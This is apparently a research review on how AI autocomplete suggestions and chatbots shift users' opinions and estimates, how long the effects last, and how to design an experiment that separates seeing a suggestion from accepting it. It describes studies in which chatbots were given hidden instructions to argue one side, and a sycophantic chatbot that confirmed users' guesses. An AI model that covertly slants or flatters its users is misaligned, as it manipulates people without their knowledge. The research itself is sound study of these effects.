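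*Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments* (Yoon and Fong, 2019) followed students for longer, and the students knew they might have to buy what they bid for. They drew a random price between $0 and $99 and said whether they would buy each of six products, such as a keyboard or a humidifier, at that price. Then they named the most they would pay. Each extra dollar in the random price raised that amount by 24 cents (margin of error 18 to 30). Four or eight weeks later, it still raised the amount by 12 cents (4 to 20) among the 150 students who completed the study. Among students who also named their amounts after one week, the effect was already weaker by then and did not weaken significantly afterward.

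The random price's influence can last even if people don't name an amount of their own at first. In a second experiment with 628 people, about half said only whether they would buy at the random price, then named an amount a week later. Each extra dollar in the random price raised those amounts by about 13 cents. Among people who had also named an amount at the start, the effect fell from about 31 cents to 11 over the week.

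Many of these people had presumably refused to buy at the random price, much like users who reject an AI's figure, but the averages also include people who agreed to buy. In a third experiment, people who had seen a high random price named prices no higher a week later, on average, than people who had seen none. The effect of lower prices was more stable. People are most likely to refuse high prices, so rejected numbers may lose their influence sooner, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

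How long the effect lasts probably also depends on how much attention people pay to the suggestion when they first see it. According to Yoon and Fong, earlier research found that anchoring did not last when people considered the number while mentally busy with something else. A writer who glances at a grey-text suggestion while composing a sentence is also busy, so any direct effect on her may not last the week. If she develops the suggestion's idea into a paragraph of her own, the effect could well last longer.

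### Repeated claims after a month

The illusory truth effect has the best data on fading, because Henderson and colleagues designed their study to follow it over time. People sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, then rated the truth of some of them, mixed with new ones, on four occasions. Each occasion used different statements, so people had read each repeated statement only once before rating it.

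| Time since reading | Repeated minus new (7-point scale) | Share of first gap left | Odds of a higher rating, relative to new statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.68 | 100% | 2.8 times (2.6 to 3.1) |
| One day | 0.39 | 57% | 1.8 times (1.7 to 1.9) |
| One week | 0.27 | 40% | 1.4 times (1.4 to 1.5) |
| One month | 0.14 | 21% | 1.2 times (1.1 to 1.3) |

The effect shrank more in the first day than in the rest of the month. It halved between the end of the first week and the end of the month, a loss of about 18% a week.

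The 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues had found no such decline. The average difference between repeated and new statements was 0.48 SD within a day, 0.43 within a week and 0.48 after longer delays. But those averages mostly came from different studies with different people and tasks. Henderson and colleagues' result is more convincing because they tested the same people with the same procedure each time. Of two other experiments that compared a delay of minutes with one of a week, one found an effect only after a week, and the other found a smaller effect after a week than after minutes.

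Henderson and colleagues chose statements that few people would know to be true or false, and they warn that the result may not apply to topics people have strong beliefs about. The effect of a claim about standardized testing could fade faster if the writer already knows many arguments against it.

### Three weeks after talking to a chatbot

Velez and colleagues write that research has found chatbots can change people's minds, "sometimes durably", and the studies they cite include *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. In such studies, people have a conversation with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them, so the effects could easily outlast those of a suggestion.

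Velez and colleagues also ran a side experiment on their own platform before the main trial. For about a week in July 2026, they randomly assigned 4,423 people to a chatbot with hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The instructions applied only when social media came up, and the researchers paid people to discuss it.

In a survey taken while the instructions were still active, people with the one-sided chatbot were 0.168 SD more favourable to social media than the others (margin of error 0.095 to 0.240). Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101 SD (0.02 to 0.18). It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD from the fifth week to the eighth, and at about nine weeks it was 0.027 SD, not significantly different from zero. Each of the later figures has a margin of error of about ±0.08, so the data fit a steady decline about as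 well as an early drop followed by a plateau.

The effect lasted longer for some answers than for others. People with the one-sided chatbot agreed less that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.19 SD at first and still by about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. Their answers about whether social media does more good than harm for mental health differed by only 0.07 SD at first and by close to zero after five weeks. People may have remembered something about the evidence after the change in their overall verdict had faded. Jakesch and colleagues also asked for an overall verdict in their co-writing experiment on social media.

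The side experiment was not preregistered, and it compared the one-sided chatbot with a balanced one, not with a chatbot that had no instruction.

The main trial on basic income can't show how long its effects lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the end but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, there is also no follow-up of the much larger effect of the open conversation.

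The covert effect may have faded. In the unplanned analysis of people with recent openings for the topic, it was 0.122 SD among those who had an opening on the day of the survey and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the previous week. However, people with a recent opening probably talk about money and work more often, so they may have heard the argument more times as well as more recently.

### Does a bias remain once the AI is gone?

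*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot) shows that people can pick up an AI's bias and apply it to new cases. In one experiment, 50 people judged 150 arrays of faces alone, then 300 more with an AI that called about 65% of arrays "more sad", although only half were. They gave their own answer each time before seeing the AI's. Working alone, they called 49.9% of arrays "more sad". With the AI, their initial answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first 50 trials and 61.4% in the last 50.

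People couldn't have copied the AI's answer to the current array. But they had sometimes switched to its answer on earlier arrays, so the drift may partly come from answers they accepted. The experiment ended while people were still using the AI, so it doesn't show whether the bias would have lasted without it.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Before seeing the AI's estimate, they decided how much weight it should get in a joint answer, so they could neither copy nor reject it. An AI that overstated the percentage by an average of 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points. Here too, the researchers measured the bias while people were still working with the AI.

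Only the experiment with AI-generated images tested people after they had stopped seeing the AI's output. Fifty people looked at 100 sets of three portraits of "financial managers", each set for 1.5 seconds. The image generator had made 85% of its managers White men. Before and after seeing the portraits, people repeatedly picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from photographs of six people of different races and genders. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% afterwards. Among 50 people who looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The changes in the two groups differed by about 7 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 13 points.

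These people had no answer to accept, so the result is evidence that exposure alone can bias a judgement and that the bias can continue after the exposure ends. But they took the second test directly after seeing the portraits and were not tested again later. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the bias lasts.

### Do small doses add up?

When people use an assistant repeatedly, each dose of influence may wear off before the next one arrives, or the doses may add up. A simple model covers both cases:

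new level = retention × old level + dose.

Retention is the share of the effect that survives from one week to the next. The level stops rising when the weekly loss equals the weekly dose:

long-run level = dose / (1 − retention).

Suppose that a writer uses a slanted assistant on the same issue once a week. Each session shifts her opinion by 0.02 SD, the middle estimate for everyday use, and 80% of the effect survives each week. Her opinion has shifted by 0.02 SD after the first session, 0.036 after the second and 0.049 after the third. In the long run it reaches

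0.02 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.10 SD.

If she then stops using the assistant, about 0.01 SD is left after ten weeks. The result depends heavily on the retention rate:

| Weekly retention | After 1 session (SD) | After 10 sessions (SD) | Long run (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 80% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The side experiment on social media gives a rough idea of how quickly the effect fades. The estimated effect fell from 0.168 SD to 0.101 SD in three weeks, which means it kept about 84% of its size each week. By nine weeks it had fallen to 0.027 SD, which works out to about 82% each week. But the true effect at nine weeks could have been zero, or it could have been as high as 0.11 SD, which would mean it kept about 95% each week.

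A single rate is too simple if effects fade quickly at first and slowly later, as the illusory truth effect does. Only 40% of that effect was left after a week. Using 40% as the rate for every week gives a long-run level of 1.7 doses. But if 40% survives the first week and 80% of the remainder survives each week after that, the long-run level is

1 + 0.4 / (1 − 0.8) = 3 doses.

The model also assumes that every exposure has as strong an effect as the first. This probably overstates the effect of later exposures, since the first reading of a claim raises belief more than later ones do. A writer who sees the same argument every week may also notice the slant and discount the argument.

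There is little direct evidence on repeated exposure. The growing bias in the face experiment suggests that the effects can add up within a session, but an hour of rapid judgements is a poor guide to weeks of occasional writing. The UBI trial doesn't help much, because most participants rarely heard the argument.

The way the related effects fade suggests an answer between the two extremes. For a person who writes about the same issue every week, the long-run effect could plausibly be three to five times that of one session, or less if later sessions have weaker effects. Someone who writes about it twice a year would lose nearly all of the first effect before the second session, even if 80% of the effect carried over from each week to the next.

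## Which experiment would separate seeing from accepting?

The estimate of 0.1 SD for a writing session depends on a guess about how much of the co-writing effect comes from seeing suggestions alone. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning some people to see suggestions they cannot insert. In the existing experiments, people decided for themselves whether to accept any suggestions.

### The effect on never-accepters

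*Never-accepters* are people who would accept none of the suggestions if they saw them. Let Y(1) be the opinion a person would report after writing with suggestions on screen, and Y(0) the opinion the same person would report after writing without them. Let A be 0 if she would accept no suggestions and 1 if she would accept any. The target is

effect on never-accepters = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] among people with A = 0.

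In words, this is how far seeing suggestions shifts opinions, on average, among people who would use none of them.

In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin named groups like this *principal strata*. A person's stratum depends on what she would do if shown the suggestions, so a never-accepter randomly assigned to the control group is still a never-accepter. Such groups are useful because treatment doesn't change which stratum a person belongs to and any comparison within a stratum is a causal effect, according to *Principal Stratification*, a set of lecture slides from Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

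Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who decline a treatment. Nguyen, Stuart and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for principal ignorability violation*, call the effect on such people the noncomplier average causal effect and explain why ordinary trial data can't reveal it. Applied to writing assistants, the group with suggestions supplies half of the comparison, because the never-accepters in it are simply the people who accepted nothing. The control group supplies only a mixture. If 30% of people are never-accepters, then

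control average = 0.3 × (never-accepters' average) + 0.7 × (everyone else's average).

Researchers know the control average and the 30%, but not the two averages on the right. A larger sample makes the control average more precise but still leaves one equation with two unknowns.

### What assumptions and bounds can add

The standard solution assumes that seeing a suggestion without accepting it has no effect, which is what the experiment needs to test. Under this assumption, called the *exclusion restriction*, an offer affects people only if they take it up, so its effect on people who never take it up is zero, as *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) states. This is reasonable for a pill that someone never takes. But a writer can read a suggestion without accepting it, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against the assumption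 when people who decline a treatment still receive some of its active ingredients.

Without that assumption, the data give only a range of possible effects. *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance* (Kédagni, Wu and Cui, 2024) derives the narrowest possible range by considering extreme cases. The never-accepters could be the 30% of the control group whose opinions are closest to the AI's side, or the 30% whose opinions are furthest from it. If opinions follow a bell curve, those two groups average 1.16 SD above and below the control average. The range is therefore 2.3 SD wide, which is too wide to detect an effect of 0.1 SD.

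Measuring opinions beforehand narrows the range, but not enough. If earlier opinions explain 70% of the variation in later ones, and people accept suggestions equally often regardless of their earlier opinion, the range is still about 1.3 standard deviations wide.

A third approach assumes *principal ignorability*. This means that among people with the same baseline characteristics, never-accepters and everyone else would have had the same average opinion without suggestions. The assumption gives a single estimate, but no data can test it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking how the estimate changes if the assumption is wrong by various amounts. Suppose that, without suggestions, never-accepters would have been δ SD closer to the AI's side than otherwise similar people. With 30% never-accepters,

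corrected effect = estimated effect − 0.7 × δ.

An estimated effect of 0.10 SD would disappear if δ were 0.14. A difference that small could easily go unnoticed.

Better baseline questions make the assumption more believable. Nguyen and colleagues use the example of JOBS II, a trial that randomly offered unemployed people either a week of job-search training or a booklet. Only a little over half of those offered the training attended, but the researchers had asked everyone beforehand how motivated they would be to attend a hypothetical course like it.

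A writing experiment could go further and observe behaviour in a practice session. A week before the main task, everyone would write about a neutral subject, such as a favourite meal, with suggestions they can accept. Those who accept none are probably never-accepters. Because the session comes before random assignment, researchers can compare the refusers who later see slanted suggestions with those who don't, without any untestable assumption. The refusers wouldn't be exactly the never-accepters, though, since someone may accept a phrase about a meal and refuse every claim about standardized testing.

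A more general objection to the target, raised in *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events*, is that effects on principal strata concern an unknown part of the population, and that estimating them requires assumptions no real experiment could prove false. This is a good reason to control what people can do with a suggestion, so that nobody needs to work out who would have refused it.

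### Five groups

In the proposed experiment, everyone writes about standardized testing, and chance decides which of five versions of the writing tool they get.

| Group | What people see | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | An empty editor | Changes that come from writing the essay alone |
| Off-topic | Suggestions about fracking | Effects of being interrupted |
| List | The arguments about testing, before writing | Effects of the information alone |
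| Display-only | Suggestions about testing that nobody can insert | Effects of accepting text |
| Acceptable | The same suggestions with a working accept key | – |

The display-only group is central to the design. Comparing it with the group that sees no suggestions measures the effect of seeing them, including any effect of being interrupted. Comparing it with the off-topic group excludes the effect of interruption, since grey text appears in both groups as people write.

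*Who gets hired, paid and liked*, from the UChicago Data Science Institute, describes an experiment with such a control group. Participants read the résumés of two similar job candidates, Jennifer and John, and evaluated them from memory. An autocomplete tool suggested phrases about Jennifer's competence to some participants and phrases about her warmth to others. The control group got neutral suggestions, so everyone wrote with the tool running.

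The list and the display-only suggestions contain the same arguments, and people can't insert either, so any difference between their effects would come from how and when the arguments appear. In the 2026 testing experiment, autocomplete had more effect than a list, but people could also accept its text. If the list shifted opinions by 0.06 SD, display-only suggestions by 0.10 SD and suggestions people can accept by 0.20 SD, then 0.04 SD of the 0.14 SD gap between the list and autocomplete would come from presenting the arguments at the cursor, and 0.10 SD from being able to insert them. For a fair comparison, the list should show one argument at a time, for about as long as the suggestions stay on screen.

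The display-only result is an average over everyone, including people who would have accepted text. An average of 0.10 SD could mean that everyone moved by 0.10 SD, or that the 30% who never accept suggestions moved by 0.33 SD and nobody else moved. The practice session would help tell these cases apart, because researchers could separately analyze the people who refused suggestions during practice.

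### Both sides, in words written beforehand

Within the list, display-only and acceptable groups, chance should also decide whether the arguments favour or oppose testing. The effect is then

(average opinion after favourable arguments − average opinion after opposing arguments) / 2.

If the tool puts everyone in a bad mood and makes them 0.05 SD more critical of testing, both averages shift equally and the effect cancels out. However, the formula doesn't show whether one side's arguments had more effect than the other's. It also gives 0.1 if favourable arguments shift opinions by 0.2 SD and opposing ones do nothing, so researchers should compare each side with the group that saw no suggestions.

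Everyone on a given side should see the same suggestions. A live model's suggestions would follow each writer's plans, and they would also differ between writers who can only see suggestions and writers who can accept them. Once a writer accepts a sentence about fairness, the model continues from that sentence, so her next suggestions differ from those shown to someone who couldn't accept it.

Researchers could instead write matched pairs of complete sentences in advance, such as "Tests hold every applicant to the same standard" and "Tests reward families who can pay for tutoring." The tool would show one sentence each time a writer finishes a sentence of her own, and remove it when she starts typing again. If everyone has to write at least six sentences, each writer will get at least five suggestions.

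Fixed sentences will fit some essays badly, which probably makes them less persuasive than suggestions from a live model. Adding a group with a live model and a working accept key would show how much less influence the fixed sentences have, and would link the results to the earlier experiments.

Fixed suggestions also make it easier to measure effects on the topics people write about. Bhat and colleagues simulated when suggestions would have appeared to people who had no assistant. In the new experiment, researchers could record when the group without suggestions would have seen the sentence about fairness, then compare how many people in each group mention fairness in their next two sentences.

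### Writing about something else

The display-only group can't show whether suggestions change opinions directly or by changing what people write. It would help to add a group that writes about fracking while display-only suggestions about testing appear. Because these people don't write an essay about testing, such an essay can't influence their opinions. Afterwards, everyone would answer the same questions about testing.

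Suppose the suggestions shift opinions on testing by 0.10 SD among people who write about testing, and by 0.04 SD among people who write about fracking. Reading alone would then explain 0.04 SD, and the other 0.06 SD would depend on writing about testing. If the shift were 0.10 SD in both groups, explanations based on people's own writing, such as cognitive dissonance and self-persuasion, would look unnecessary.

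The main weakness is that people writing about fracking may pay little attention to sentences about testing, which would make the direct route look weaker than it is. To address this, another group could write nothing and instead watch a replay of a stranger's session on testing, with the same suggestions at the same pace, and then answer the survey. Bhat and colleagues used similar replays in their interviews. The stranger's essay should be the same for everyone, so that only the suggestions differ.

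Having everyone write about testing and adjusting statistically for what they wrote would be cheaper but less reliable, because what people write isn't randomly assigned. Someone who is already coming round to the AI's view will write a more favourable essay and give more favourable answers, even if neither caused the other.

### Threats and remedies

An accept key that doesn't work may annoy people in the display-only group. The simplest remedy is to tell them that this version of the tool shows suggestions but can't insert them, and never to mention an accept key. If the annoyance is the same whichever side of the argument the suggestions favor, it cancels out when researchers compare the two sides. But it could also make people read less or leave the study, so researchers should compare dropout between the groups.

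If participants are not told that the accept key is disabled, those who never try to accept a suggestion would have the same experience as never-accepters in the group whose key works. Any difference between the two groups would then come from people who tried to accept something. But those people would think the tool was broken, which is probably too serious a drawback.

Some people may retype a suggestion by hand, which counts as accepting it, although they would have to remember the text because it disappears when they start typing. Researchers can define word-for-word copying in advance and report how many people did it. Putting the idea in one's own words wouldn't count as copying, because it is part of the effect under study. Researchers shouldn't exclude the copiers, since that would select people by what they did with a suggestion and bring back the selection problem. Copying is unlikely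 to matter much if it is rare. If 5% of the group retype a suggestion and this moves them by an extra 0.5 SD, the group's average rises by only 0.025 SD.

Deliberately rejecting a suggestion may harden some people's opposition, and their shift away from the AI's side could cancel out other people's shift towards it in the average. The spread of opinions would reveal little, because the standard deviation would grow by only about 4% if half of the group moved 0.3 SD towards the AI's side and half moved 0.3 SD away. Researchers could learn more by measuring baseline opinions and estimating the effect separately for people who started on the AI's side and people who started against it. They could also have a random half of the display-only group click "dismiss" before they continue typing, to test whether actively rejecting a suggestion has a different effect from ignoring it.

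Participants may guess the purpose and answer as they think the researchers want. Comparing the two sides doesn't remove this problem, because people who see favourable suggestions may guess that they should become more favourable. The 2026 experiments mixed the key questions with questions on unrelated topics, which is worth copying. To measure how much such guesses matter, researchers could also add two small groups. Just before the final survey, they could tell one group that they expect people to move towards the AI's side, and the other that they expect people to move away from it. If the two groups give nearly the same answers, guesses about the purpose can't explain much.

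Asking for opinions beforehand may make people feel committed to their first answer, as Jakesch and colleagues feared. Asking weeks earlier, among many other questions, should reduce this risk. Leaving the question out for a random quarter of participants would show whether asking it makes a difference.

Some people will never read the suggestions. A recognition test can estimate how many did. After the opinion questions, participants see a list of sentences and say which ones appeared while they were writing. Half of the sentences did appear, and half come from a set that only other participants saw. If people say yes to 60% of the sentences they saw and 35% of those they didn't, and if they guess equally often about forgotten and new sentences, the share they remember is

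(0.60 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.38.

A low score on the test can mean that people read the sentences but forgot them. The test has to come last because seeing the claims again could make people more likely to believe them.

Eye tracking can show whether a writer looked at a suggestion and for how long, but not whether she understood it. It also makes participants aware that the researchers care where they look, so it suits a smaller laboratory study better than the main experiment.

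Neither measure justifies comparing only the readers with the whole control group, because readers select themselves just as non-accepters do. A better design would randomly assign some participants to an extra display-only group, who must name each suggestion's topic before they continue typing. They shouldn't be asked whether the claim is true, because judging truth nearly eliminated the effect of repetition in earlier experiments. If this group's opinions don't change either, inattention is a poor explanation for a null result.

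### Making acceptance harder

Researchers could also let everyone accept suggestions but make accepting harder for some people. Everyone would see the same suggestions, but a random half could accept them with one key press and the rest would need several steps. If the second group accepts fewer suggestions but its opinions shift just as far, accepting text probably isn't what changes minds.

Tao and colleagues showed that such a change can work. Requiring students to give written reasons made them accept fewer flawed suggestions, but did not significantly change how often they accepted sound ones (81% without the requirement, 86% with it).

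Suppose 70% of people accept something when it is easy and 40% when it is hard, and the easy group ends up 0.06 SD closer to the AI's side. The standard formula gives

effect of accepting = 0.06 / (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.2 SD.

This estimate applies only to people whose acceptance depends on how easy it is, and it doesn't directly measure the effect of seeing, since both groups see the suggestions. Researchers could add a group that sees no suggestions and try to estimate that effect by subtraction. If the easy version shifts opinions by 0.20 SD on average, and accepting shifts the opinions of the 70% who accept by 0.20 SD each, then accepting accounts for 0.14 SD and seeing for the remaining 0.06 SD. But this assumes that accepting has the same effect on everyone who accepts.

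The formula requires three assumptions, which Kédagni and colleagues set out for experiments in general. One is random assignment, which is easy to ensure. Another is the exclusion restriction, which here means that the difficulty of accepting suggestions affects opinions only by changing whether people accept any. That is doubtful, because people who have to justify a choice also think about it more. In the study by Tao and colleagues, students who didn't simply accept everything took a median of 297 seconds over their decisions if they had to give reasons, and 121 seconds if they didn't. A key that makes accepting easy could also lead people to accept five sentences instead of one, which a yes-or-no measure of acceptance would not record.

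The third assumption, *monotonicity*, is that making acceptance harder never leads anyone to accept something they would otherwise have refused. Someone who starts writing a reason for rejecting a suggestion might talk herself into accepting it. Violations can give the estimated effect the wrong sign. In a simulation by Kédagni and colleagues, a treatment raised outcomes by 4.9 points among people the encouragement led to take it and by 1.2 among people it put off, but the standard formula gave an effect of −1.7. They also reanalysed a real experiment that randomly gave people information, and found that the three assumptions could not all be true.

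Adding a short delay before the accept key works would probably prompt less reflection than asking for written reasons. But display-only suggestions are the better main test, because they reduce acceptance to almost zero and don't require assuming monotonicity or dividing by a change in acceptance. Varying the delay would be a useful supplement. If seeing suggestions, rather than accepting them, shifts opinions, the shift should be about the same size with an instant key, a delayed key and no key.

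### Numbers and verdicts

Nobody can stop a pathologist from typing the AI's number, so numerical advice has no exact display-only version. Researchers can instead give everyone a good reason to reject the number. In the tissue example, the AI's estimate is randomly 80% or 20%, and the software explains the counting mistake behind it. The pathologist confirms that she understands the mistake and then gives her own estimate. If estimates average 43% after the high number and 39% after the low one, the remaining pull is

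(43 − 39) / (80 − 20) = 0.07.

The AI's number is random, so it carries no information about the tissue. If the final estimates are still related to it, the reason can't be that both reflect the truth, as it could be in the study of pathologists and a real AI. Some experts may still adopt the number exactly. Researchers should report how many do, but keep them in the comparison.

The experiment should also vary whether people write down their own estimate before seeing the AI's, which gives them an answer to return to. Another group should estimate twice without any AI, to show how much people's answers change without its influence.

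For verdicts, the procedure in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* is a good starting point. People changed their answer only 0.3% of the time when the AI agreed with them and 33% of the time when it disagreed, so few of the switches after disagreement would have happened anyway. Asking for a probability before and after the AI's verdict would also show whether people who kept their answer became less sure of it. Asking about the same faces a week later, without the AI, would show whether any doubt lasted.

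## What sample, outcomes and decision rules would settle the matter?

Showing people suggestions they can't insert would separate the effect of seeing suggestions from the effect of accepting them, but a small experiment could not distinguish an effect of 0.1 SD from no effect. A decisive experiment needs about 1,400 people in each group and about 100 different issues. It also needs a rule, set before data collection, for when an effect is too small to matter.

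### How many people?

The usual target is a 90% chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided 5% test. For two groups of equal size,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d² ≈ 21 / d².

Here *d* is the true effect in SD units, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 1.28 from the 90% power. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample size.

Measuring opinions before the writing task greatly reduces the number of participants needed, because most of the variation in final answers comes from differences that already existed. If the baseline correlates at 0.8 with the outcome, it explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance, and adjusting for it cuts the required sample to 36% of what it would otherwise be.

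| True effect (SD) | People per group | With the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 525 | 190 |
| 0.1 | 2,100 | 760 |
| 0.05 | 8,400 | 3,000 |

A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for a good baseline. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's opinion on basic income and got a standard error of 0.018 SD. Without the adjustment it would have been roughly 0.035 to 0.04, so adjusting improved precision about as much as quadrupling the sample would have. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* reports robust evidence that asking twice is sound, even in very short surveys, despite the worry that people stick to their first answer.

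Using suggestions from both sides reduces the required sample further, because an effect of 0.05 SD in each direction produces a gap of 0.10 SD between the two sides. Detecting that gap takes 2,100 people per side without a baseline measure and 760 with one.

### When is an effect too small to matter?

A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is absent, though psychologists often write as if it did. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one social psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant test.

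For an equivalence test, researchers first choose the smallest effect that matters, say 0.05 SD. They then run two one-sided tests, one against a true effect of 0.05 or more and one against a true effect of −0.05 or less. If they reject both, they conclude that the effect is too small to matter. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

Velez and colleagues, for example, estimated an effect of 0.034 SD, with a 90% interval from about 0.004 to 0.064. Their trial therefore rules out an effect of 0.1 SD but not one of 0.05 SD.

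If the true effect is zero, the sample needed for 90% power is

people per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.645)² / margin² ≈ 21.6 / margin².

Ruling out an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 8,700 people per group without a baseline, but only about 780 per side with a baseline and suggestions from both sides.

The choice of margin is partly a value judgement. An effect of 0.05 SD is the low end of the estimate for a writing session. It would shift answers to an evenly divided question by about 2 percentage points, and perhaps by 0.4 points in everyday use if a fifth of the effect remains. Someone worried about an assistant with hundreds of millions of users might reasonably want a margin of 0.02 SD, but that would require about 54,000 people per group without a baseline measurement. When there is no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the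 available sample can reliably test.

Another rule sets the margin at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. Lakens illustrates it with a replication about organic food and moral judgement. For the 2023 co-writing experiment, with about 500 people per group, the margin would be roughly 0.1 SD. But this rule tests only whether the original study was big enough to find the effect, not whether the effect matters.

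Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a much wider margin. They had 557 people try to work out a rule behind sets of three numbers with a chatbot's help. One version of the chatbot was instructed to offer examples that confirmed people's guesses, and another was not. Confidence rose by 9.5 points with the first and 5.4 with the second. Batista and Griffiths called these increases equivalent because the difference was reliably below 11.3 points, or half a standard deviation. They also called the two versions equivalent in the share of people who found the rule, although the margin of 11.9 percentage points was larger than either share (8.4% and 5.9%).

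An equivalence margin of half an SD would be too wide for judging unaccepted suggestions. The whole survey effect in the 2023 experiment was at most 0.22 SD, so it would count as equivalent to zero, and 88 people per group could be enough to produce that result.

### Why one issue is not enough

Researchers tend to choose issues on which people can be persuaded. Jakesch and colleagues picked social media from a website of controversial questions partly because they thought views on it were not too entrenched for constructive debate. Velez and colleagues chose basic income for a similar reason. Neither issue was chosen at random from the topics people write about.

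*Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling* (Clifford, Leeper and Rainey, 2024) proposes studying many topics instead of one. Researchers draw issues at random from a long list, run the same experiment on each, and estimate both the average effect and how much effects vary across issues. In the paper's data on party cues (telling people which party backs a policy), the standard deviation across issues was about 0.1 on the usual scale.

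If the effects of suggestions vary that much between issues, a result from one issue is a poor guide to the rest. The 2023 survey effect of 0.22 SD has a margin of error of about ±0.12 as an estimate for social media, but the margin would be about ±0.23 if the same figure were used for issues in general.

Recruiting more people doesn't reduce this part of the error, because

standard error from the choice of issues = 0.1 / √(number of issues).

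Four issues, the number in the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, leave a standard error of at least 0.05 SD however many people take part. Twenty-five leave 0.02. With a baseline and both sides, the sample needed to rule out an average effect of 0.05 SD is as follows:

| Issues | Standard error from issues alone (SD) | People per side for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | No sample is large enough |
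| 25 | 0.02 | No sample is large enough (power is about 60% at best) |
| 50 | 0.014 | 5,800 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1,400 |

This table assumes that suggestions move people toward the suggested view on some issues and away from it on others, with an average effect of zero. If suggestions had no effect on any issue, there would be no variation between issues, and 25 issues with 780 people per side would be enough. Nobody can know that in advance, and adding issues costs much less than adding people, so 100 issues is the safer choice. Each person would still write about only one issue. With 14 people per side on each issue, the experiment would give a good estimate of the average effect but almost no information about standardized testing in particular.

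Three of the five groups in the proposed experiment are split between favourable and opposing arguments, which makes eight groups of 1,400, or 11,200 people in total. If a fifth drop out, the researchers need to recruit 14,000, which would cost $140,000 at $10 each. A team with less money could run only the display-only groups, with 2,800 people, and still answer the main question. Detecting smaller differences takes more people. If the effect of display-only suggestions exceeds that of a list of the same arguments by 0.04 SD, 1,400 people per side would give at most a 70% chance of detecting the difference.

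### One primary outcome for each effect

Researchers should name one primary outcome for each effect to limit false positives. AI suggestions that are numbers or verdicts need separate experiments, with samples planned in the same way.

| Effect on | Primary outcome | Comparison | Smallest effect that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Average of four questions about the policy, soon after writing | Favourable and opposing display-only suggestions | 0.05 SD |
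| Topics | Whether the writer raises a suggestion's topic in her next two sentences | Display-only and no suggestions, at the same points in the essay | 2 percentage points |
| Belief in a claim | Truth rating, after the opinion questions | Claims the writer saw and claims she didn't | 0.1 SD |
| Numerical estimates | Estimate after the software explains the AI's mistake | High and low AI numbers | 5% of the gap between the numbers |
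| Verdicts | Stated probability after the software explains the AI's mistake | Opposite AI verdicts | 2 percentage points |

The opinion questions should ask about the policy without repeating the suggestions' wording, or they will partly measure whether a familiar claim seems truer. All participants should rate the truth of the same mix of claims from both sides, so this task doesn't push later answers in one direction.

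Each row tests a separate claim, so a clear effect on topics can't make up for a missing effect on opinions. If researchers want to conclude only that suggestions influence at least one of the five outcomes, they should use a significance threshold of 0.01 for each test instead of 0.05.

### Who accepted, and who dropped out?

The main comparison doesn't depend on who accepted what, but the researchers will also want to describe the people who didn't accept suggestions in the groups that can insert text. They therefore need a fixed definition of acceptance. A reasonable one is that a person accepted a suggestion if she inserted even one word of it, including words she later deleted, or typed six or more of its words in a row after seeing it.

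Some people will write six matching words by coincidence, and the group without suggestions shows how often this happens. If 1% of that group and 4% of the display-only groups have a match, about 3% of the display-only groups probably copied by hand. Bhat and colleagues used an open-source platform that already logs every keystroke, when each suggestion appears, and whether the writer accepts, edits or ignores it. A program could classify everyone from these logs before anyone links the logs to the opinion answers.

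Dropouts can undo random assignment. In the number-rule experiment, 16.1% of people who saw random examples gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. This hardly matters there because the effects were so large, but it could invalidate the result of a study of suggestions. If the people who left would have scored 0.5 SD lower than those who stayed, dropout rates like these would create a false difference of 0.07 SD between the groups.

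Three precautions would help with dropout. The software should assign people to groups only after they finish their first sentence, so that nobody leaves before then because of their group. Analysts should keep everyone who answers the opinion questions in the group they were assigned to. Researchers should also offer a random sample of dropouts a larger payment to answer the questions and check whether they differ from everyone else. Velez and colleagues got answers from 81% of each group, and had planned in advance to test for uneven dropout and reweight the data if they found it.

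### A day, a week and a month

Participants should answer the opinion questions again after a day, a week and a month. The one-day follow-up matters because such effects may fade fastest at first. If 80% of people respond after a month, the margin of error will be about ±0.03 SD, which is small enough to detect a remaining effect of 0.06 SD but not one of 0.02 SD. Related effects suggest that the remaining effect will fall between those two values.

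People may also repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent, which would make the effect look more durable than it is. Two extra display-only groups, one for each side, could give their opinions for the first time after a month. If these two groups differ as much as the two sides do among people who answered every survey, the wish to seem consistent isn't the explanation.

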